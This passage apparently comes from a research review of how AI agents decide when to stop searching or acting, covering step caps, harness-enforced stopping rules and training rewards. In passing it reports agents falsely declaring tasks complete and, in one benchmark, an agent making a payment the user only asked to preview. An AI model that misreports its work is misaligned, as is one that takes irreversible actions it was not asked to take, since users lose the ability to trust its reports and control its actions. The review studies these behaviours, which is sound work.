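Recognising an infeasible subgoal takes some exploration because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an option can seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu. An agent that gives up quickly may therefore abandon subgoals it could have completed, and the four Claude models in the study show signs of this. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 spent 9.5 and 12.1 steps on an infeasible subgoal and completed 86 to 87% of the feasible ones, while Sonnet 5 and the older Opus 4.7 spent 39.8 and 32.2 steps and completed 89 to 91%. But GPT-5.6 Terra spent only 12.1 steps on an infeasible subgoal and completed 92.8% of the feasible ones, so giving up sooner doesn't always mean completing fewer feasible subgoals.

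A successful run can contain a long unproductive stretch. Opus 5 once went 59 steps without progress, taking actions unrelated to the goal. It still completed every subgoal in that run, so a check of the final result would have given it full marks.

For the eight closed models, 74 to 90% of steps aimed at feasible subgoals made progress, whereas only 6 to 22% of the search episodes in Liu and Zhu's study found new evidence. The two measures aren't equivalent, because filling in a form field counts as progress even though it reveals nothing new. Still, the figures suggest that an agent operating software wastes a smaller share of its steps than an agent searching for a fact, at least when the goal is achievable.

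Weaker models take many of their extra steps because they miss what they are trying to click. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. Minimax M3 often missed the button when it tried to close a window, for example. It took 201 steps per task largely because of such misses, and stopping it sooner would have saved steps but not made its clicks more accurate.

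### Repeats and loops

Some of the repetition in the WebArena study had a similar cause. Shahnovsky and Dror classed 21% of the WebArena agent's actions as repetitive, and 19% of the planning agent's. Sometimes the agent chose a sensible action but wrote it in a format the harness couldn't read, so nothing happened. In other cases a valid action failed for no visible reason. The agent tried again, and the harness ended the run if the agent repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page.

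These percentages probably overstate how many actions were unnecessary. In the paper's example, an agent clicks the same filter twice in a row, and both clicks count as repetitive although the first was necessary. If most repeats came in pairs, only about half of the 21% was unnecessary. The planning agent also took more steps in total but repeated itself slightly less, so most of its extra steps were unnecessary actions that it did not repeat.

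The measure also misses longer loops, because it counts only identical actions in succession. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops on real phones. It tested twelve models on 350 everyday tasks in 94 commercial apps, with a limit of 60 steps and 40 minutes per task. In one run, the agent moved from its starting screen to a new one, misjudged what to do next, and went back. It repeated this until the run timed out. No action was identical to the one before it, so the count would have been zero. Catching this kind of loop requires a detector that compares screens as well as actions.

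Sui and colleagues attribute these loops to the agent losing track of which screens it has visited and what it did there. They found the problem mainly in models trained specifically to operate interfaces, the best of which completed 42.3% of the tasks. General-purpose models were better at detecting their errors and backing out. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0%.

The general-purpose models had a different source of extra steps, their slowness. The screen could change while the model was deciding where to tap, for instance when a recommendation appeared and pushed the list down. The tap then opened the wrong item, and the agent had to go back and try again. Going back was the right decision, so these steps are not over-exploration, but they still count against the agent in any step ratio.

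### When a longer path is worth taking

Operator's runs were long partly because it deliberately checked its work. Xue and co-workers saw it routinely reread the task's requirements and correct filters it had missed or set wrongly. Checking filters was sensible, since filtering and sorting errors still caused 57.7% of its failures. But Claude Computer Use 3.7 came within five percentage points of Operator's success rate with a much lower step ratio, which suggests that many of Operator's extra steps contributed little.

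As with a search, a check is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for the steps it takes. If a correct result is worth 1 and each step carries a penalty of 0.05, a one-step check is worthwhile when it has more than a 5% chance of finding an error that the agent can then fix with little added penalty. Checking a page after setting five filters probably meets that standard, but checking it again when nothing has changed almost never does. The exception is a page that changes by itself, such as one showing the progress of a software deployment, where the agent has to look again to find out whether the job has finished.

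Comparing models with similar success rates is a less certain way to identify wasted steps. Sonnet 5 took twice as many steps per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and completed only 1.6 percentage points more of the tasks, but it may have needed the extra steps. Wang and co-workers suggest that smaller models use additional steps to make up for their lower capacity, in which case cutting those steps would lower the success rate. Researchers have to run the same model with different step limits to find out. Sol took fewer steps but cost more per task, at $9.56 compared with $2.47 for Sonnet 5.

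The harm a step can do also depends on whether it can be undone. Cristescu and co-workers found that agents lacked reliable ways to explore without risking irreversible actions. In *AndroidDaily*, a run fails if the agent makes a payment that the user only asked to preview, even if every earlier step was correct.

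## Why agents keep searching after judging results useless

Agents spend many steps looking for menu options that don't exist and running searches that return nothing new. At least five explanations are possible:

- The agent misjudges results and takes useless ones for useful.
- It recognises useless results but believes that another search will probably succeed.
- It doesn't know that its steps are limited or that they cost anything.
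- It forgets what it has already tried.
- Its training rewarded correct answers without teaching it when to stop.

An agent that keeps searching because it misjudges results needs better judgment, but one that judges them correctly and keeps searching needs a way to turn its judgments into a decision to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by deliberately breaking an agent's search tool.

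### A search tool that fails on purpose

Each HotpotQA question in the experiment came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions, choosing from the three in *ReAct* (search, lookup and finish). To make a search fail, the researchers replaced its result with one of another question's paragraphs, so they knew at every step whether the result could help.

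A good agent shouldn't abandon a tool at the first failure, because the tool may recover. The researchers tested six patterns: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked for two results and then failed from the third onwards. They averaged success over all six, so an agent would do badly if it always gave up early or never gave up.

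After each result, they asked the model whether that result was useful or useless. Like Soudani and colleagues, they asked in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded. They tested seven agents: the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, an open model trained specifically to answer questions with a search tool.

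### Accurate judgments, little action

When the tool failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. This excludes Sonnet 5, for which the researchers lack the necessary records. Four of the agents called a needed paragraph useful 77 to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time, so these five were not simply calling everything useless. Search-R1, however, also called 89% of genuine results useless.

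Yet the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. On the rest, the agents nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Haiku 4.5 often had enough information to answer but kept searching. When forced to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions (40%). In one run, it recalled at step 6 that a person named Barlow was in a band, a fact it needed for the answer, but it kept searching and never answered. The three smallest models were right 15 to 17% of the time when forced to answer at the same point, compared with 0.5 to 6.5% when they kept searching.

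These comparisons rely on hindsight, because the agent could not know that a tool would never recover after failing five times, as happened in these runs. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which studies agents on long business-like tasks, argues that the loss from failing to act on knowledge should be measured against a reference policy with the same information as the agent. By that standard, a sixth search may be defensible, but using every remaining action on almost every question is harder to defend.

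An agent could still have a reason to continue if it thought the next search was likely to succeed. In a separate copy of the conversation, Zhang and Wan asked the three smallest models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing, so mistaken beliefs may explain part of its behaviour. But Qwen2.5-7B was too optimistic about answering immediately, and it still often continued. When its own estimates favoured answering, it continued 267 times out of 2,443, and Llama-3.1-8B continued 32 times out of 595. The estimates a model gives on request may not be the ones that guide its actions, but they don't support the idea that agents keep searching because they expect it to improve their chance of success.

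### Comparing agents at the same step

If an agent answers more often after five useless results than after two, it may be responding to the results or just to the passing of time. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored highly on a simple comparison of this kind. Zhang and Wan therefore compared agents at the same step but with different histories:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

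They calculated this difference after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average.

Suppose an agent has received five results in each of two runs. In run A, it judged all five useless. In run B, it judged only the second useful, so its current streak of useless results is three. An agent that stops because useless results are accumulating should answer more often in run A, which makes Δ positive. An agent that stops at a set time answers equally often in both, so Δ is zero. Δ is negative if the agent answers more often in run B.

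All four open models had a negative Δ, from −0.02 to −0.11. This doesn't by itself prove bad stopping, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of a streak of useless judgments separately from that of earlier useful results. For the three smallest models, each additional useless judgment lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so a longer streak did not make them more likely to stop.

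### Telling the agent more

The basic prompt did not mention a limit on actions or warn that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Continuing to search could be a sensible response, so the researchers added the missing information in stages. Each cell in the table gives average success over the six failure patterns, followed by Δ.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
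|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2%, −0.11 | 26.3%, −0.02 | 44.8%, −0.06 | 50.9%, −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3%, −0.16 | 26.9%, −0.19 | 42.3%, −0.32 | 51.7%, +0.01 |
| Stated budget | 32.8%, −0.18 | 31.2%, −0.10 | 46.4%, −0.20 | 58.1%, 0.00 |
| Stopping rule in words | 20.6%, −0.31 | 26.7%, +0.09 | 43.9%, −0.18 | 52.6%, +0.08 |
| Price per call | 32.6%, −0.18 | 31.7%, −0.17 | 45.8%, −0.19 | 57.5%, +0.09 |
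| Running count of useless results | 36.0%, −0.24 | 26.6%, −0.14 | 42.6%, −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 23.7%, +0.33 | 32.8%, +0.37 | 47.4%, +0.33 | 57.2%, +0.33 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5%, +0.21 | 33.7%, +0.27 | 47.8%, +0.20 | 57.8%, +0.19 |

When the prompt allowed Qwen3-8B to answer from its own knowledge if the search results didn't help, it answered earlier. Its success rate with a permanently broken tool rose from 0.7% to 20.0%, but its success rate with a tool that recovered after three failures fell from 50.0% to 36.7%. With the recovering tool, it answered 55% of questions too early, before receiving any genuine result.

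**Stated budget.** The prompt now also gave the limit of eight actions, warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and showed how many actions remained. All four models succeeded more often, as did the Gemini agent that was shown its budget on BrowseComp. But with a broken tool, the three smallest models gave 51 to 79% of their answers on the last possible action.

When the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, the same three models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. With a broken tool, Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.0 tool calls per question to 14.4, and its success rate fell from 5.7% to 5.0%. These agents used nearly all of their budget before answering, however poor the results were. The larger budget affected Qwen3-32B less. It answered at about the seventh action instead of the sixth, but still made 46% more calls for almost no gain.

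The prompt allowed models to answer from memory and instructed them to stop after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 followed this instruction even partly. On the 200 questions used to test it, Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 51.8% to 56.1%, compared with 61.1% when the harness enforced the rule.

In addition to the budget, the prompt offered one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 for each search or lookup. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, usually at its seventh action, and reached 66.3%, higher than with the enforced rule. Some of that lead may come from a fix for badly formatted replies that its enforced-rule run lacked. Haiku's Δ, calculated here from when the tool failed rather than from the agent's judgments, was close to zero, so the model was not responding to the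 number of useless results.

In the running-count condition, the harness added the agent's judgment and current streak to the conversation after every result, then prompted it to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B's success nearly doubled, but only because it answered early regardless of the results. This condition is also evidence against forgetting as an explanation, at least in runs this short, because the agent could see the count.

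A stated budget helped every open model, so information about limits clearly matters. But the higher success rates don't show that agents were responding to their search results. Waiting until the deadline to answer loses nothing if the deadline never changes and calls are free, but it wastes as much searching as the limit allows if calls cost money or somebody raises the limit.

The researchers also tested whether agents stay with a broken tool because leaving it means giving up, by adding a slower backup search tool that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, so having an alternative did help these two models. Llama-3.1-8B switched on only 17% and got 5.0% of the questions right, compared with 49.7% when its main tool worked.

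### Making the harness stop the search

Under the enforced rule, the harness leaves the agent only the finish action after five consecutive results that the agent has judged useless. A useful result resets the count to zero. The researchers chose five by trying different thresholds on 100 separate questions.

With a permanently broken tool, success rose from 0% to 38.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 2.7% to 26.7% for Qwen3-32B, and from 0% to 14.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over all six patterns, the gains for these models were 9.7, 6.3 and 6.4 percentage points respectively, and the other two general-purpose open models gained 2.6 and 4.5 points. Doubling the budget barely changed when agents answered or how many calls they made. The rule produces a positive Δ automatically, so only the higher success and the stable stopping point count as findings.

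Randomly labeling results useless, as often as the agents did, performed 1 to 3 points worse than using the agents' judgments. A simple word-matching test, which labeled a result useless if it contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words, did about as well as the judgments, probably because the replacement paragraphs were about unrelated subjects.

The rule requires an extra model call after each result, but this can be avoided because agents often write in their reasoning that a result is irrelevant. A program that searched for such remarks came within one point of the enforced rule's success rate for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models. The program didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom writes down a judgment.

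With a broken tool, Qwen2.5-7B often answered after a single useless result, long before the rule could apply. Stating the budget reduced these early answers, which is why combining the budget with the rule worked much better for this model than the rule alone.

The rule stops an agent too early when the tool recovers just after the threshold. When the tool failed five times and then worked, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. When the tool recovered after four failures, the rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's success from 11.7% to 16.7% and made no clear difference for the other three open models.

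Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without the rule, it gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions with a broken tool, and it answered somewhat more often after a longer series of failures at the same step. But in the run with the rule, the rule took effect on 65 questions, and on 29 of those the agent without the rule had used up its budget. The rule raised its success with a broken tool from 40% to 51%. Over all six patterns the gain was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance with only 100 questions.

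Longer reasoning did not produce the same improvement. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered on 97% of questions with a broken tool, up from 11%, but it also answered before any genuine result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that reasoning helped with a different decision, whether to call a tool that the task requires. An ordinary version of the larger Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points. With a reasoning version, the difference was only 2.0 points. In those tasks, the right action was always to use a tool. Stopping a search requires keeping track of a growing series of results, and more reasoning may not help with that.

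The simulated failures limit how far these results extend, because real tools return partial, outdated or misleading pages, while most of the replacement paragraphs were obviously irrelevant. Harder tests used on-topic paragraphs without the answer, or the right pages with the key sentences removed. The four open models still called these results useless 76 to 97% of the time, and after five such results in a row they gave an answer on 2 to 23% of questions. The gap between judging and acting persisted but was smaller for some models.

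A threshold of five also suits a collection of ten paragraphs better than the open web. A rule like this might have ended Kimi K2.6's search through the American states long before it reached Idaho.

### Whether an agent's own searches distort its judgment

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, blame the model's judgment instead. They argue that a model judges search results less objectively when it chose the search itself, a tendency they call inertia bias. To test this, they ran queries on Google and collected 245 cases in which human annotators agreed that the results were clearly irrelevant, so the agent should search again, and 209 in which at least one page was worth opening.

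Each model received every case in two forms, one where the conversation showed the model making the search and one where the same results appeared as outside reference material. When the results were irrelevant, six general-purpose models chose to search again 14 to 39 percentage points more often if the results appeared as outside material. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 20.4% to 59.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 67.8% to 81.6%.

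Some of this difference is a general shift towards searching again. When a page was worth opening, the same models were 1 to 12 points less likely to open it if the search wasn't theirs. These losses were smaller than the gains, so the models were still better at telling good results from bad ones when the search wasn't theirs. The effect didn't depend on any of 18 simple features of the results, such as their length or number.

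The test records a model's next action but not its judgment of the results. *From Inertia to Objectivity* itself reports that agents often keep opening pages they have already recognised as irrelevant, which could also happen if they judged the pages correctly but failed to act on that judgment. In the broken-tool experiment, the agent's judgments were almost always right even though the copied conversation included its own searches. Google results that only look relevant are harder to dismiss than a paragraph about something else, so distorted judgment probably contributes more in those cases.

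Stopping also means different things in the two studies. In the Google test, the right response to bad results was another search, so an agent could pass every case and still never stop searching.

The proposed remedy is to filter search results in a separate model call, outside the agent's main record. This call receives only the task, the query and the results, and decides which pages are worth opening or whether to rewrite the query. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, a GPT-4o agent averaged 9.8 searches without a filter, 8.9 with a filter given the full record, and 7.6 with a filter given only the task, query and results. In a separate test on 165 GAIA questions, removing this isolated filter lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of four questions. The filter can also reject useful pages, as it did with a company's annual report that contained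 the figure the agent needed, because the search summary gave only the title and date.

### Whether agents forget what they have found

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, attribute repeated searches to memory that degrades as the record of a run grows. In one example, the agent had to name the mother of the screenwriter of *WarGames*. A passage in the second round identified her as the actress Jane Greer. By rounds eight to ten, the agent was discussing the film's screenwriters without mentioning their mothers, and its final answer was wrong.

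In one test of how much memory matters, agents searched longer when their record was erased after every round, leaving only the question and the latest result. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini. On 500 MuSiQue questions, the average run of an agent built on the *ReAct* loop grew from 5.1 rounds to 6.9, close to the maximum of seven, while its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 12.2%. The median run of IRCoT, which alternates between a sentence of reasoning and a search, grew from five rounds to its maximum of ten.

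The researchers then gave notes to the agents whose records they had erased. After each round, a separate model call added new facts and open questions, and the harness periodically condensed the notes to about six items. With notes in ordinary prose, accuracy reached 36.8% for the *ReAct* agent and 25.9% for IRCoT, compared with 29.6% and 14.4% with their full records. But their runs were no shorter than with full records. The *ReAct* agent averaged 5.2 rounds, and IRCoT averaged 6.9, up from 5.9. A third agent, MemGPT, which manages its own memory, did stop sooner, after 2.6 rounds instead of 5.9.

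Forgetting therefore explains some lost evidence and repeated work, but better memory alone doesn't reliably make an agent stop. Kausik and colleagues used a separate mechanism for that, which they call an exhaustion gate. It ends the search when, for two rounds in a row,

J ≥ 0.6 and U ≤ 0.3

where J is the overlap in words between the current query and recent ones, and U is the share of retrieved passages that are new. The harness then makes the agent answer from what it has.

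The gate raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on questions about long conversations, 2.8 on MuSiQue and 6.9 on questions about code when added to agents with their ordinary records. The gain on code questions comes mostly from IRCoT, which gained 16.2 points and used 39% fewer tokens. ReAct gained 2.3 points on the same questions and used 3% more tokens. The gate also requires an agent with some memory. When MemGPT's memory was missing, stopping it early on MuSiQue lowered accuracy by 9.0 points.

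The researchers compared the gate with asking a language model whether the search had stalled. For IRCoT on the code questions, a cautious prompt lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and used 159% more tokens, because the model kept recommending another search. A neutral prompt used 56% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. The judgments in the broken-tool experiment were accurate, but they were about whether one paragraph was useful, which is much easier to decide than whether a whole line of search is exhausted.

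### What training rewards

Many search agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists Search-R1's reward as an exact match between the model's answer and the correct one. With this reward, a correct answer after two searches earns as much as one after ten. Some rewards encourage searching directly. ReZero rewards retrying, and Pangu DeepDiver rewards extra search calls.

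Developers have mostly assumed that rewarding correct answers also teaches good search habits, but *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) notes that few studies have checked. *SAAS* tested this in training experiments. By step 50, the model searched on almost every question, although the share it could answer without searching later rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The same reward can also teach agents not to search. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained the searching member of a team of agents on final answers alone. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The agents finished with an answer much more often, but accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

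Small differences between rewards also affect how runs end. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards based on the answer. With credit only for exact matches, 22.8% of runs reached their limit or ended without a readable answer. The figure fell to 12.7% with credit for partly correct answers, and to 5.0% with additional credit for correct formatting. A reward based on answers alone gives an agent little guidance on when to stop, so training may produce agents that search too much or too little.

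Search-R1 gives some direct evidence that training on answers can fail to teach an agent to stop searching when results are useless. In the broken-tool experiment, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer series of failures. It answered after five useless judgments on 18% of questions, more than most of the other agents, but its judgments were unreliable because it called nearly everything useless. Search-R1 is one small model with its own prompt, so other agents trained this way may behave differently.

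Training can change when an agent stops searching if the reward accounts for unnecessary searches. *SAAS* first trains a model using a reward based only on its answers, then penalises unnecessary searches in attempts that gave the correct answer. Compared with Search-R1 on a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of redundant searches from 18.9% to 6.3% and raised accuracy from 42.9% to 48.7%. Applying the penalty from the start instead lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, because the model had not yet learned to search well.

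Another approach is to reward the model for choosing the right next action after a search. *From Inertia to Objectivity* trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly with this reward. The trained model rejected irrelevant results 66.9% of the time when the search was its own and 68.6% when it wasn't, so almost none of the bias remained.

Current models may still have a broader tendency to act when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline. The models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. Training that mostly rewards completed tasks could produce this difference, although the benchmark doesn't test the cause.

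## Fixed limits on steps and tool calls

A step cap is the simplest stopping rule. The harness counts the agent's steps and stops the run at a fixed number. This requires no judgment from the agent, which helps because agents often keep searching after judging their results useless. But the same limit applies to every run, so it can stop an agent that is two clicks from finishing.

### What the harness counts

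A harness can also limit tool calls, tokens, money or time, and the choice affects which agents the limit restricts. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long browsing tasks with a limit of 100 steps, where each model call counted as one step. GPT-5.4 sent an average of 2.03 actions per call, such as typing a query and pressing Enter, while Claude Opus 4.6 always sent one. The same limit therefore allowed GPT-5.4 about twice as many actions.

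A limit on tokens tracks cost more closely than a limit on steps, because later steps use more tokens. A limit on money also reflects price differences between models and tools. A limit on time suits a user who is waiting for the result, but a slow website can use it up.

Some developers limit both steps and time. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent released by the company Minitap. In the first tests, each AndroidWorld task had a limit of 400 steps and 30 minutes. The developers later raised the limits to 1,500 steps and an hour, where a step is a move between the agent's internal components, not a tap on the screen. A typical task took the first version under five minutes, so these limits mainly guard against runaway runs. The agent's average success rate rose from 83.2% to 98.0% between the two versions, but the developers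 also changed much else, so the higher limits may have contributed little.

### What happens at the limit

The harness can end the run and record a failure, which discards whatever the agent has found. Favreau and colleagues counted any task that reached a limit as failed, and Liu and Zhu recorded a run without an answer as incomplete.

Alternatively, an agent that reaches its limit can be forced to give a final answer. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 102 series of questions about figures and tables in research papers. An agent had ten steps for each question. If it used them all without answering, it got one more response to summarise its exploration and give an answer.

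Forcing a search agent to answer takes one extra model call and can improve its results considerably, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the broken-tool experiment. But most of Haiku's forced answers were wrong, so forcing an answer is a poor choice where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Forcing an answer helps less when the agent is operating software, because a written answer doesn't save a document or submit a form. The harness may also stop the run partway through a change, leaving only some records updated.

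### When a cap costs little

Liu and Zhu estimated the cost of a cap from their 4,980 finished runs without repeating any of them. For a limit of K searches, they calculated

A_K = (1/N) × Σ s × g_K

Here N is the number of questions, 830. For each question, s is 1 if the agent's full run gave the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. The term g_K is 1 if the run found its first gold document within K searches, or if it never found one. Runs that never found one count as safe because the cap couldn't have made them lose a gold document.

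Suppose an agent answers seven of ten questions correctly. It finds a gold document within 20 searches in five of those seven runs, finds its first at search 26 in another, and never finds one in the last. With a cap of 20 searches, A_K is 6/10, so the agent keeps six of its seven correct answers, or 86% of its accuracy.

By this estimate, each agent retains 86.3 to 92.4% of its accuracy with a cap of 20 searches and 97.0 to 99.8% with a cap of 40. Losses in these ranges would lower the accuracy of GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, by between 6 and 10 percentage points with a cap of 20 and by about 2 at most with a cap of 40.

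The formula assumes that an agent stopped at search 20 would give the same answer as it did after its full run. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that cutting runs short could lower accuracy further. The formula requires only the first gold document, but the answer may depend on a later one. An agent may also need more steps to work out the answer from documents it already has, as Tongyi DeepResearch apparently did.

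However, the formula counts only the correct answers that a cap would lose, not those it would gain. For example, a cap with a forced answer might have produced correct answers in some of the runs where Tongyi DeepResearch found a gold document but then overflowed its context.

The savings also vary between agents. A cap of 20 searches would leave most of GLM 5.1's runs unchanged but shorten the median run of gpt-oss-120b by 13 searches.

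The figure of 20 applies to a fixed collection of documents. On the open web, the agents that Liu and Zhu tested averaged about 65 or more searches and page visits per question, so a cap of 20 would interrupt far more runs. The estimate doesn't show how many correct answers agents would still reach there under that cap.

Dong and colleagues repeated their runs with different limits. When they raised the limit from 5 tool calls to 10, the agents completed more of the question series, and far fewer runs failed because they reached the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 made almost no difference.

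Part of this plateau comes from the test's design. A series counts as a success only if every answer is correct, and the agent has to answer the last question from what it has already collected, with its tools switched off. Extra tool calls could therefore help with the last question only by improving the evidence collected beforehand. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the last ones. When the agent could use tools on the last question too, success rose substantially. The result shows that 10 calls were enough to gather evidence for one question about a few papers, but not that tool use had stopped being helpful.

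### When a cap costs a lot

The tasks in *Odysseys* need many more steps. In one, the agent must make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York, leave each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab, and summarize the hospitals that appear most often. Jang and colleagues divided each task into about six requirements, and a judge model checked each requirement separately. A task counts as completed only if the agent meets all of them.

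Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks with a cap of 100 steps and 76.5% with a cap of 200. The paper also gives these results as 86 and 153 tasks out of 200, but 86 tasks would be 43.0%. The separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 89, which is 44.5%, so 86 is probably the error. The gain is at least 32 percentage points in either case.

The lower cap interrupted 39% of the runs, nearly all on harder tasks. At 100 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones. A cap that looks generous for the average task can therefore be too low for a whole class of tasks.

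More steps didn't help a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B. It had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus 4.6 went from about 10% to 64.5% on the same tasks when its step cap doubled. Qwen often switched back and forth between tabs without getting closer to meeting any of the requirements, and only about a tenth of its runs lasted 200 steps.

Even Opus 4.6 wasted some of the extra steps. In one run, while planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May. It used all 200 steps without writing the summary the user had asked for.

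Raising the cap helps less on shorter desktop tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, VLAA-GUI, on 361 OSWorld tasks with five models and three caps.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.75% | 73.85% | 77.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.58% | 71.00% | 74.89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.69% | 66.80% | 72.47% |
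| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.13% | 71.11% | 71.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.15% | 63.14% | 68.77% |

Every model gained more when the cap rose from 15 to 50 steps than when it rose from 50 to 100. Sonnet 4.6 solved only about two more tasks after the second increase. The order of the models also depends on the cap. Sonnet 4.6 was well ahead of Opus 4.5 at 15 steps, level with it at 50 and behind it at 100.

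With a cap of 100 steps, 91.9% of Sonnet 4.6's failures ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete. A higher cap can't help a run that the agent has already ended, which helps explain why Sonnet 4.6 stopped improving. In *Odysseys*, by contrast, the harness stopped many of Opus 4.6's unsuccessful runs while they were still under way. Checking how many failures reached the cap therefore helps in deciding whether to raise it.

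False claims of completion can be reduced by checking them and sending the agent back to work if the check fails, but this uses more steps. With Gemini 3 Flash, Han and colleagues found that such a check lowered the success rate from 66.0% to 63.1% with a cap of 50 steps and raised it from 67.3% to 68.8% with a cap of 100. The agent may have needed the extra steps to act on a rejection, although differences of five to ten tasks could also be due to chance.

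### Extra steps that agents waste

On some tasks, a higher cap brings no improvement, even for a strong model. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with caps of 15 and 25 steps. The agent kept structured notes on its progress. According to the benchmark's automatic check, it completed 49 tasks with the 15-step cap and 43 with the 25-step cap.

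Much of that apparent drop came from the check. People who reviewed the failed runs found successes the check had rejected, often because of the answer's format. The corrected totals were 58 and 57. In a second pair of runs, the agent also received written guidance on how to do most of the tasks, and its corrected total rose from 61 to 63. Each condition had only one run per task, so neither difference means much, but ten extra steps clearly didn't produce a gain like the one in *Odysseys*.

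The reviewers then classified the 102 failures from the runs with guidance and a cap of 25. In 32 of them, the main problem was that the agent scrolled up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. In another 12, the agent repeated an action or a search, or kept moving between the same pages. Repetition therefore accounts for 43% of the failures. Another 13 runs ended before the agent had reached the page it needed, and these runs are the most likely to have benefited from a higher cap. In 13 more, the agent answered too soon, with steps left.

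Gan and colleagues warn that a longer run gives an agent more chances to leave a correct state, for instance by overwriting a correctly filled form field. This seems to have been rare in their data. They could measure progress in 40 of the failed runs that used up the cap, and the agent did not meet all the requirements at any point in any of them. Its best progress in these runs averaged 56.2% of the task. Continuing after completion was the main cause of at most one of the 102 failures.

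Guidance sometimes reduced the number of steps the agent took. On the 20 tasks that the agent completed only with guidance, it averaged 8.9 actions with guidance and 15.0 without, and the number of runs that reached the cap fell from seven to one. The average effect across all tasks is smaller, because these 20 are the ones where guidance worked. On 14 other tasks, the agent succeeded only without guidance.

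### Comparing agents under different caps

A higher cap can raise an agent's success rate by itself, so two agents with different caps are hard to compare. They are still hard to compare under the same cap if one uses far more tokens per step.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) examines three add-ons that extract lessons from earlier tasks and supply them to the agent on later ones. The add-ons use tokens by calling a model to write the lessons and by lengthening the agent's prompts. The researchers compared agents with add-ons, capped at 10 steps, to a plain agent capped at 15. The plain agent also had duplicate text removed from its page descriptions, which saved tokens.

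The table gives average results with Gemini 3 Flash on 655 WebArena tasks. The plain agent's averages at 10 steps are its results on the four sites, weighted by the number of tasks on each site.

| Agent | Step cap | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 42.6% | 63,900 |
| Plain | 15 | 44.8% | 73,600 |
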